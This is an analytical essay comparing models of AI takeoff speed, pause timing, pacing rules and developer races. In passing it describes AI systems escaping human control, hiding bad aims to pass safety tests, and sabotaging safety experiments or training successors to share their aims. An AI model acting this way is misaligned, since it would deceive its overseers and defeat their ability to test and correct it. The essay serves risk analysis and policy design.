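Suppose the United States can delay its takeoff by twelve months before a rival catches up. It could use the whole year at the start, save it for the end or spread it out. The choice matters because a month of delay is more useful at some capability levels than at others. Stronger systems are more dangerous to keep running, so each month of waiting adds more risk later in the takeoff. Researchers may also learn more from studying those systems. But a lesson can only reduce risks still to come, so one learned in the first month helps for much longer than one learned in the last.

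### A takeoff that speeds up

Gan's model follows one lab from Automated Coder, where its capability F is 0, to TED-AI, where F is 1. The lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. The pace of progress is

pace = φ(F) × (computing power used for capability research)^0.5

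The power of 0.5 means the lab needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast. The factor φ(F) is how much the lab's own AI speeds up research, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff. Total computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months, which by itself makes research about 2.8 times as fast. The two effects multiply, so research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The lab takes 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to TED-AI and three months to cover the rest.

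Meanwhile the lab builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S. The hazard rate combines this with the two kinds of danger:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of running a system of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Both halve each time S rises by 0.69. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, S grows by 0.086 a month. Half of this growth needs none of that computing power, because the lab learns from the models it already has in use. The other half grows in proportion to the square root of safety research's share. Moving all computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, therefore makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

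At the end of the full-speed takeoff, the state and step hazards are each 2.82 a month before accounting for safety knowledge, or 5.64 together. S is then 18 × 0.086, or 1.55, which reduces the hazard rate to 1.20 a month. A month at that rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start of the takeoff, the hazard rate is 0.0047 a month.

The model's inputs come from three places:

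| Where the inputs come from | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Judgments borrowed from the AI Futures Project | An 18-month takeoff at full speed with a 75 percent risk; a 40 percent risk under enforced limits; three leading companies; about a year for a rival to catch up |
| Gan's illustrative assumptions | How computing power grows and how the lab divides it; the tenfold boost from AI; equal state and step hazard at full speed; three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range |
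| Values calculated to fit | The overall speed of research, the overall level of hazard, and the safety productivity of 0.086 a month |

Some data support the assumed growth in computing power, since the amount used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Nobody has measured the inputs that describe danger or safety research.

At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. This is mostly because Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range and that the lab crosses that half in three months. If every unit of capability carried the same hazard, half of the total would still fall in the last three months because the lab's progress accelerates.

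### Promising both safety and speed

A government that slows AI down may want to promise that the danger will never exceed some level and that no rival will overtake. Gan tests whether the government can keep both promises. For the first, Gan caps the monthly hazard rate at 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At full speed, the lab exceeds this cap in month 13. For the second, no capability level may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

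The calculation has three steps:

1. **Knowledge needed.** Without safety knowledge, running the final system carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve that about 5.8 times.
2. **Time to learn it.** With all computing power in safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months. The lab needs at least 17.2 months.
3. **Time available.** The takeoff can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. The lab could therefore learn enough only if safety productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

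If productivity is below 0.57 times its fitted value, no arrangement of pauses can keep both promises. At half the fitted value, for example, learning alone would take more than 34 months.

Even above 0.57, the lab can't do only safety research indefinitely, because it would never build the final system. Gan proposes that the lab first spend a year only on safety research, holding capability at Automated Coder. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so an eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. The lab can then repeat its original capability research with that eighth and use the rest for safety research, reaching every capability level exactly a year later than on the full-speed path.

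This plan fulfills both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because a lab that is still advancing faces step hazard as well as state hazard, which doubles the danger at the end and requires one more halving. Whether a better plan could succeed between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

The plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe if safety productivity is exactly 0.69 times the fitted value, and a 2 percent risk if it equals the fitted value. But customers get no service for 30 months, which reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13 percent. A government confident that productivity is at least the fitted value could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, after which customers get 39 percent of computing power. That would reduce the five-year value of services by only 4.1 percent and leave a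 risk of about 8 percent.

The ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total risk. A hazard rate that stayed at 0.0492 for 30 months would add up to 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is slightly higher than at full speed. The plan's total risk is much lower because the year of learning keeps the hazard rate far below the ceiling for most of the takeoff.

Learning first also relies on early lessons still applying to the final systems. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless between Automated Coder and TED-AI, the plan needs productivity of 1.07 times the fitted value. Doubts like Amodei's about studying weak models are therefore a reason to be less confident in learning first.

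### Pausing early or late

In Gan's takeoff, the value of a month of delay starts at 0.117, then falls steadily and becomes negative at month 15.9. About two thirds of the total hazard is still ahead at that point. Another month of research would remove about 0.08 of it, but the system the lab is already running would add just as much. By month 17, a month of waiting would add about 0.18 and remove less than 0.06.

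The cutoff shifts by a few weeks depending on what the lab does during the delay. A short delay is worthwhile until month 16.7 if the lab moves its capability research budget into safety, and until month 14.8 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

These figures assume that researchers learn equally fast throughout the takeoff. Gan compares starting dates for a single twelve-month pause to see whether better research later would justify waiting. During the pause, the computing power normally used for capability research goes to safety. The lab then resumes its original path a year late.

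| Safety research | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, all knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive by the end, all knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive throughout, half of knowledge lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive by the end, half of knowledge lost | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

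Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only if research becomes more productive and early lessons also fade, and even then by only 3 points. One reason is that capability rises slowly at first. After nine months the lab has covered less than a fifth of the distance to TED-AI, so research is only about 20 percent more productive than at the start. By the time research is three times as productive, the systems are too dangerous to keep running for another year.

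A ceiling on monthly hazard can leave even less choice about when to pause. In the case in the table's last row, a ceiling of 0.15, about three times the original, requires the twelve-month pause to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, the lab learns too little of lasting use to make the final systems safe enough, and if it begins later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. Under the original ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works.

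Computing power also keeps growing during a pause. In the comparison above, the lab resumes at its old pace and gives the extra computing power to customers. If it instead returns half of its computing power to capability research, a twelve-month pause at the start delays TED-AI by only about five months.

In Gan's model, catching up after a pause reduces risk because the lab spends less time with its most dangerous systems. An immediate pause lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The pause adds 0.028 of hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. But if the pause starts after month 12.8, the waiting adds more hazard than the later speed removes.

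This result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the burst of progress after a pause could add more hazard than it prevents.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then waiting

Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully.

Bostrom favors pausing late because he expects safety research to improve suddenly once the real system exists. Before then, researchers can study weaker models and develop theories, but they don't know which design will matter. Afterwards, they can run the actual system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

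He expects the burst to fade as researchers solve the easier problems. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about another year. It would then return to roughly its old pace for several years before becoming very slow. In many of the cases he models, the best pause lasts months or a few years, because researchers then learn too little to justify waiting longer.

When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how quickly AGI arrives, the best choice is often to speed it up. In one example, AGI would normally take five years to develop, but the best time to launch it is after 1.3 years.

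The advice to hurry depends on Bostrom's choice to count years of life for people alive today, not just the risk of catastrophe. Hurrying can benefit people who would otherwise die before AGI arrives, even if it makes extinction more likely. In these models, Bostrom also adjusts the years for quality and gives later ones less weight.

In an invented example, launching AGI today would carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. Each year of research before AGI removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and a short pause afterwards halves whatever is left.

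| | AGI arrives in five years | AGI arrives in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction at launch | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| Chance that a typical person lives until AGI arrives | 88.2% | 97.5% |
| Chance that this person survives the launch too | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Hurrying gives the typical person a slightly better chance of surviving but makes extinction about one and a half times as likely. Someone concerned only with extinction would choose the slower route, unless other dangers canceled its 7.7-point advantage.

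The case for a late pause depends less on whose lives count. If safety research surges once AGI exists, someone who cares only about extinction should also want to use it, and would probably wait longer than Bostrom recommends.

Readers of the paper objected that most people alive today care about humanity's future as well as their own lifespans. One argued that the choice of ethical view determines the answer before any modelling. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks its implications are worth working out as one part of a more plausible view. He added another reason to pause late, which is that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, and people could then wait longer.

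The length of a late pause could also depend on what researchers find. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it is first built. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. A system with an 80 percent risk will usually fail, but a few tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

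Real tests might be much less reliable if, as Kokotajlo fears, an AI hides its bad aims. Repeated passes would then lead people to launch early in the case where they most needed to wait.

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than their advice suggests. Gan's earliest possible pause begins once an Automated Coder exists, and Bostrom doesn't define AGI precisely enough to rule out counting such a system as AGI. A pause at that point could therefore come early in a takeoff but after the safety windfall begins.

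Bostrom's and Gan's models differ on what makes waiting dangerous. In Bostrom's models, AGI can't cause a catastrophe until people launch it, so waiting does harm mainly because people keep dying of ordinary causes. In Gan's model, the lab's current system could escape human control at any time. The best time to pause therefore depends on how securely a lab can contain a powerful system while studying it. With very good containment, the state hazard from such an escape would be low, and a late pause would be much safer than Gan's figures suggest.

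### Where different rules add time

The AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing American AI companies consist of four rules.

**A temporary pause**, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers, adds time at whatever capability level they have reached. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap, partly because companies could use the time to prepare training data for when the pause ends.

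Under **fixed shares of computing power**, companies would have to reserve, for example, at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. They would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because its competitors would get the results too.

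Limiting capability research to a fixed share of computing power adds most of the extra time early in the takeoff. Gan's version leaves 7.7 percent for capability research and delays TED-AI by twelve months. The model's formula implies that about eleven of those months come before the lab is halfway to TED-AI. The second half, which carries most of the danger, takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9. The rule has little effect later because total computing power keeps growing, so even a small share eventually becomes large.

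A limit on the AI used for research, such as allowing only models at least nine months old, adds most of its time late in the takeoff, when progress is fastest. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research, giving society more time to adapt.

**A risk limit** would require companies to keep the danger, as judged by outside assessors, below a level set by the government. It would add time where the assessors find the most danger. Companies could move ahead when they show that doing so is safe, saving the extra time for more capable systems.

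The AI Futures Project would rather add time late in the takeoff, because it thinks that going too fast is most dangerous then and that smarter AIs can help more with alignment and governance. It therefore prefers a well-run risk limit, although it considers that rule the hardest to run well.

In Gan's main scenario, the rules that act early lower risk more. The table shows how far each rule lowers the risk from 75 percent, in percentage points, when it causes up to a year of delay.

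| Rule | Where it adds time | Research equally productive throughout | Research three times as productive by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Mostly early | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with capability budget moved to safety | At its best starting date | 54.8 | 55.3 |
| Pause, with everything moved to customers | At its best starting date | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| Risk limit | Mostly late | 10.5 | 65.0 |
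| Older models for research | Mostly late | 6.8 | 18.9 |

Timing explains only part of the gap. Fixed shares also give safety research far more computing power than usual, while the customers-only pause stops dedicated safety research altogether. The fairest comparison is between the risk limit and the pause that moves the capability budget to safety, because both leave the customers' share alone and give safety research all the computing power taken from capability research. In the main scenario, the pause begins in month 1.5 and leaves a 20 percent risk, while the risk limit hardly slows the lab during the first year and leaves a 64.5 percent risk.

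If research becomes three times as productive, the ranking reverses, with the risk limit leaving a 10 percent risk and the pause still leaving about 20 percent. The earlier result that better research alone doesn't justify a later pause still holds, because the two policies slow the lab in different ways. A risk limit slows it throughout the dangerous levels, so researchers can learn from each system before the lab builds a much stronger one, whereas a pause stops it at one capability level and then lets it rush through the rest.

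Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a similar reason for spreading the time out. At each stage of development, people need long enough to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Having AIs do most of the alignment research would speed it up, but the research would still take time at every stage.

Late delay is also worse if safety research fails. When research achieves nothing in Gan's model, fixed shares raise the risk by 5 percentage points and the older-models rule raises it by 17. Both prolong the danger without reducing it, but the older-models rule prolongs it when the systems are strongest.

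### The trouble with saving time for the end

A late slowdown might never happen. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to slow down at the Automated Coder milestone could change its mind, or that AI could pass more dangerous milestones before the government agrees that this one has arrived. In Gan's scenario, the value of a month turns negative less than three months after the hazard first exceeds the ceiling, so a government that waited for clear signs of danger would have little time to act on them.

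The front-runner might also have no lead left. Carlsmith points out that a lead may not give a developer much extra time if everyone is racing. Bostrom finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leads between developers are a few months at most, and says it is unclear who is ahead.

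The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms.

Poor security is another reason to slow down early, because a stolen weak model helps a rival less than a stolen strong one. If American companies race to build a powerful system they can't protect, China could have it almost immediately. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while improving security might even give the United States a larger lead at the most dangerous levels, although the slowdown itself uses up time.

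A late pause could also last too long, because people may prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date approaches. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries it could happen if one developer or an international body controls the timing. Permanent delay would be a great loss to someone hoping for longer life, but it would increase the risk of catastrophe only if the world stayed dangerous without superintelligence.

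Bostrom warns that an early pause could weaken political support for a later one that would do more good, because people may decide the first was pointless. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to make later slowdowns easier, by setting a precedent and teaching regulators how to do it well. A short, strict pause with no visible benefit seems more likely to discredit the idea than a mild rule that companies can accept.

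The AI Futures Project's members are confident that companies should slow down sharply around the Automated Coder milestone, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about how good an immediate sharp slowdown would be, but they all support trying a moderate one now. They would particularly like companies to reserve 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for safety research.

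Giving safety more computing power need not use up any of the lead. In Gan's main scenario, taking the extra computing power from customers, and none from capability research, lowers the risk by 29 percentage points without delaying the takeoff.

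## Counting the developers and their race

The takeoff models so far follow a single lab, and rivals matter in them mainly because they limit how long the lab can wait. In reality several companies are building frontier AI, and their number can change total risk in three ways:

- **Extra systems:** each developer runs its own AI, so more developers means more systems that could cause a catastrophe.
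- **Racing:** competition changes how fast each developer goes and how much care it takes.
- **Entry:** a slower takeoff may let more developers reach the frontier.

Most models of AI competition cover only racing. Anyone who uses them to compare fast and slow takeoffs has to account separately for extra AI systems and the entry of new developers.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early account of how racing makes AI more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care, so a winner with a care level of 0.6 has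 a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

The choice of care depends partly on enmity, which is how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, the risk is

risk = 1 − μ / (enmity × number of teams)

where μ is the widest possible gap in skill between two teams. (If the fraction is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.) With μ and enmity both at 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

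Risk rises with the number of teams because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins. Taking slightly less care improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The drawback is a more dangerous AI if it wins, which with five teams happens only one time in five.

Knowing more about rivals makes the race riskier still, because a leader with a close rival takes less care in order to stay ahead. If every team can see everyone's skill, the risk in the same example is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

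More teams can also lower the risk, but only when each team knows just its own skill and skill matters much more than carelessness. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in this case, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so their model includes the risk from racing but not the risk from additional AI systems. It also leaves out calendar time, so it can't be used to test whether a longer takeoff would bring in more teams.

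*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would on average leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

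Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but make it more dangerous above the critical number. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race can be most reckless with two rivals, so adding more does not necessarily make it worse. Players in the model choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger but more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the danger depends only on the least restricted version. With many rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so players gain less from loosening restrictions. The formulas imply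 that two rivals are more reckless than three whenever the most eager player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. But if a small advantage almost guarantees victory, all players drop their restrictions, however little they value winning.

In Polborn's model, all developers end up equally reckless, because being safer than the least safe developer only reduces the chance of winning. Real developers may differ more in how cautious they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent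 with ten.

Experimental evidence on racing is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all led people to choose unsafe development, and that appetite for risk alone could not explain it. The experiment leaves out a large part of the problem, because the risk fell only on the person who took it, while an AI catastrophe would also harm developers who had been careful.

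### When rivals can hold back

In the models above, developers mostly choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits.

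Suppose that a firm advancing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both stay at the threshold, profits grow by 5 percent and there is no danger. This gives three cases:

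- **Hazard below 5 percent a year:** the extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger costs, so the firms can't sustain lasting restraint.
- **Hazard between 5 and 10 percent:** both firms would rather hold back together. But a firm that slows to half speed gives up 10 points of growth from its own progress, which isn't worthwhile if its rival will race regardless. Racing and restraint are both stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
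- **Hazard above 10 percent:** slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never does, so constant racing is no longer stable.

Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, at least when both firms recognise it. Faster safety research has the same effect. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed, the dividing lines fall to 2 and 4 percent. A naturally slow takeoff could also weaken the race, because safety research keeps up better and a firm gains less each year by going at full speed. A scorecard that always counts racing against slow takeoff would leave out this effect.

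The firms in this model care only about profit. Restraint would be easier if they also cared about harm to everyone else, and harder if they could hide progress long enough to build a lead.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop development but never restart it. Each firm worries that its rival might be irrational and never stop. When the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both stopping at once and racing to disaster are possible. Quicker detection can then make matters worse at first, because each firm can wait until it sees the other stop.

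Both of these models have exactly two firms. The second firm can make the leader go faster, but only the leader's technology creates danger.

### Three labs and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts several labs into the takeoff model from the previous section. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, every lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The main case has three labs, and the prize is half of the total value at stake.

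Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are tied wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

Suppose one of the three labs considers doing slightly less research and arriving a month later. The delay lowers its expected value by 0.25 percent because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. It also reduces the danger from the lab's own systems. If all three labs waited a month, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by the value of a month, so when one lab waits, the hazard falls by a third of that. The lab accepts the delay only if this third is at least 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must be at least 8.25 percent.

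A lab that hurries keeps the whole gain from arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals and it ignores their losses. A common rule that binds all three labs removes this mismatch. Nobody loses ground when everyone waits, so each lab loses only 0.25 percent from a month's delay, and the delay's full value counts as the benefit. The labs as a group would keep slowing down until the value of another month's delay fell to 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower than the racing lab's.

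For any number of labs N, a racing lab's hurdle is

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the total value. With three labs, the two parts are 0.75 and 7.5 percent.

| Who decides | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff length | Risk of catastrophe |
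|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In the row for three racing labs, the 18 months and 75 percent are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at exactly that speed. The model then calculates how the speed and risk would change under other arrangements.

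A takeoff of 69 months is possible only if nobody outside the rule overtakes the developers who follow it. If a foreign rival limits the delay to a year, the common rule still leaves a 47 percent risk. The fixed-shares rule in the previous section leaves a risk of about 16 percent with the same delay and the same 7.7 percent for capability research, because it also moves a lot of computing power into safety.

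The prize and the neglected danger reinforce each other. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. If labs still compete for the prize but each takes full account of the danger its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent. The prize therefore explains 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if Gan removes it after the neglected danger. These shares also change under different assumptions about the danger.

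In the table, risk rises with the number of labs only because each lab races harder. Gan lowers the hazard per lab as labs join, which keeps the industry's total danger at a given speed constant and so removes the effect of having more systems.

In another version, every added lab brings its full hazard. The hurdle is then about 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 8.0 percent with four. Four labs therefore each race slightly less hard than three, partly because each can expect a smaller share of the prize. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because the extra systems add more risk than any slowing removes.

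### Slowing down alone

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the common rule's pace and the other two can still choose freely, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, and this 18-point drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

Only about 4 of the 18 points of that reduction come from rivals slowing down in response. If the other two labs didn't react at all, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent, because the cautious lab would add very little danger itself. In a model where only the leader's systems are dangerous, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down alone lowers the danger only until its rival overtakes it.

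According to UChicago Harris, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, by contrast, a small act of restraint may lead rivals to slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. It has almost no effect on them at the values in the main case.

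Voluntary safety commitments have a similar weakness. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, labs under such an accord have as much reason to race as before. If the audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall to 54 percent, but the labs would also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up, because real companies need customers' money and the model doesn't include that among their goals.

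### Publishing everything

Open publication could in principle work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Any lab's research would also bring forward the whole industry's arrival and add to the whole industry's danger.

With three labs, a change in one lab's research has a third as much effect on both the arrival date and the hazard as the same change by all three. Each lab therefore weighs the two in the same proportion as under the common rule, and the industry slows to the same pace. Removing the prize without sharing the findings would let the labs move somewhat faster, at 0.33 percent of computing power instead of 0.06, because each would still ignore most of the danger it added.

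Gan treats this as an ideal case. If a lab delays publishing a discovery, it has a head start until it publishes, and part of the race returns. Labs also have good reason to keep their best findings private, and the result leaves open who would stop them. Foreign rivals could also read whatever is published.

The calculation holds the number of labs fixed, but full publication would help newcomers reach the frontier. The model also counts only catastrophes from misaligned AI, although published methods could help people misuse AI. The result is therefore a good argument that private leads drive the race, but a much weaker one for publishing today's most dangerous methods.

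### A slower takeoff with more developers

The formula for one developer extends easily to several. If N developers have equal hazards and fail independently, their hazards add up:

H = N × (h + k/T) × (1 − e^(−sT)) / s

As before, T is takeoff length in months, h is the monthly state hazard, k is the total step hazard and s is safety productivity. The table uses the earlier values of 0.03 for h, 1 for k and 0.086 for s.

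| Takeoff length | One developer | Two developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 5 years | 42% | 66% | 80% |
| 10 years | 36% | 59% | 74% |

With one developer, the cumulative hazard is 0.92 for a six-month takeoff and 0.54 for a five-year one. A five-year takeoff with N developers is safer than a six-month takeoff with one only if N is below 0.92/0.54, or about 1.7, so adding a second developer reverses the ranking. With three developers, a takeoff of any length is less safe than a six-month takeoff with one.

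The break-even value applies to the ratio of developers in the slow takeoff to developers in the fast one. If the fast takeoff has two developers and the slow one has three, the ratio is 1.5 and the slow takeoff is still safer, with a total catastrophe risk of 80 percent compared with 84 percent. This may be a fairer comparison than one that starts from a single developer, because several companies are already close to the frontier.

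The verdict then depends on how many developers a slower takeoff lets in. All the models above take that number as a fixed input, so they can't be used to estimate it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a post published by AI Impacts, describes a common expectation that progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together as they trade and steal technology. The post argues that a single project could still win under those conditions.

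*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists reasons why a leader's advantage might shrink or grow. Spies, leaks and departing staff help rivals catch up. But the leader can keep its discoveries secret, attract the best staff and investors, and lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter. A company that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them loses income, though, and may fall behind those that sell theirs. A long takeoff also leaves time for companies to merge or give up, so the number of developers could fall.

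### Why the danger may not multiply

Multiplying by N assumes that every developer is equally dangerous, learns only from its own safety research and fails independently of the others. All three assumptions probably make extra developers look worse than they are.

**Sharing safety findings** greatly reduces the hazard added by a developer that starts late. Suppose a second developer enters a five-year takeoff a year late, and the danger ends when the first one finishes. If the newcomer learns about safety from scratch, it adds 0.53 to the cumulative hazard, almost as much as the first developer's 0.54. If it starts with everything the first has learned and keeps up with later findings, it adds only 0.19. With two such newcomers, the five-year takeoff would be about as safe as the six-month takeoff with one developer.

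Competition may discourage labs from pooling safety research, because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs to publish their safety research, which would help counter that secrecy without giving away capability findings. Pooling may also bring diminishing returns. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab with triple the safety budget learns 1.37 times as fast. If three labs that pool their work gain only the same speedup, the risk with three developers over five years falls from 80 to 70 percent, still above the 60 percent for one developer in six months.

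**Correlated failures** also reduce the effect of extra systems. Labs use similar training methods, so a flaw in one lab's AI may be present in all of them. If c is the share of each developer's hazard that comes from such common failures, the multiplier is no longer N but

c + (1 − c) × N

Three developers stay below the break-even value of 1.7 if at least 65 percent of the hazard is common to all of them. With two developers, 29 percent is enough. Polborn's model is the extreme case, where everyone faces the same unknown danger threshold and only the most reckless player matters. Correlation leaves each developer's own risk unchanged, but it means that having a single developer gives less protection than the formula suggests.

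**Mutual checks** could lower each developer's hazard. Companies with comparable AI can test each other's systems, expose dangerous behaviour and help contain an AI that escapes. For three developers to break even through such checks alone, each one's hazard would have to fall by 43 percent, which is a large reduction to expect from companies that are also racing.

Smaller effects could be enough in combination. If half of the hazard is common to all developers, three developers create twice the hazard of one. If mutual checks then cut everyone's hazard by a fifth, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.6, and the five-year takeoff is slightly safer than the six-month takeoff with a single developer.

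Reducing the number of developers can concentrate power, a risk that the formula omits. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could ease much of the worry about one dominant project and the people who control it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but leans towards bad because it would concentrate power. If catastrophe means only losing control of AI, a merger can lower H while making a human dictatorship more likely. An analyst who counts both dangers can't assume that having one developer is safest.

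## Allowing for slow responses

Extra time during a takeoff lowers risk only if people use it. The formula for one developer assumes that safety research starts to reduce the danger on the first day, but people may take months to notice a problem and act on it. That delay can make a moderately slow takeoff more dangerous than a fast one or a very slow one.

### From warning to working response

Response lag has four parts. Suppose an AI model has begun to sabotage its developer's safety experiments:

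- **Noticing:** engineers have to spot the odd results and trace them to the model.
- **Agreeing:** the people in charge have to accept that the problem is serious and choose a response.
- **Acting:** the company has to withdraw the model, or a regulator has to order it to.
- **Taking effect:** engineers have to build a safer replacement and get every team to switch to it.

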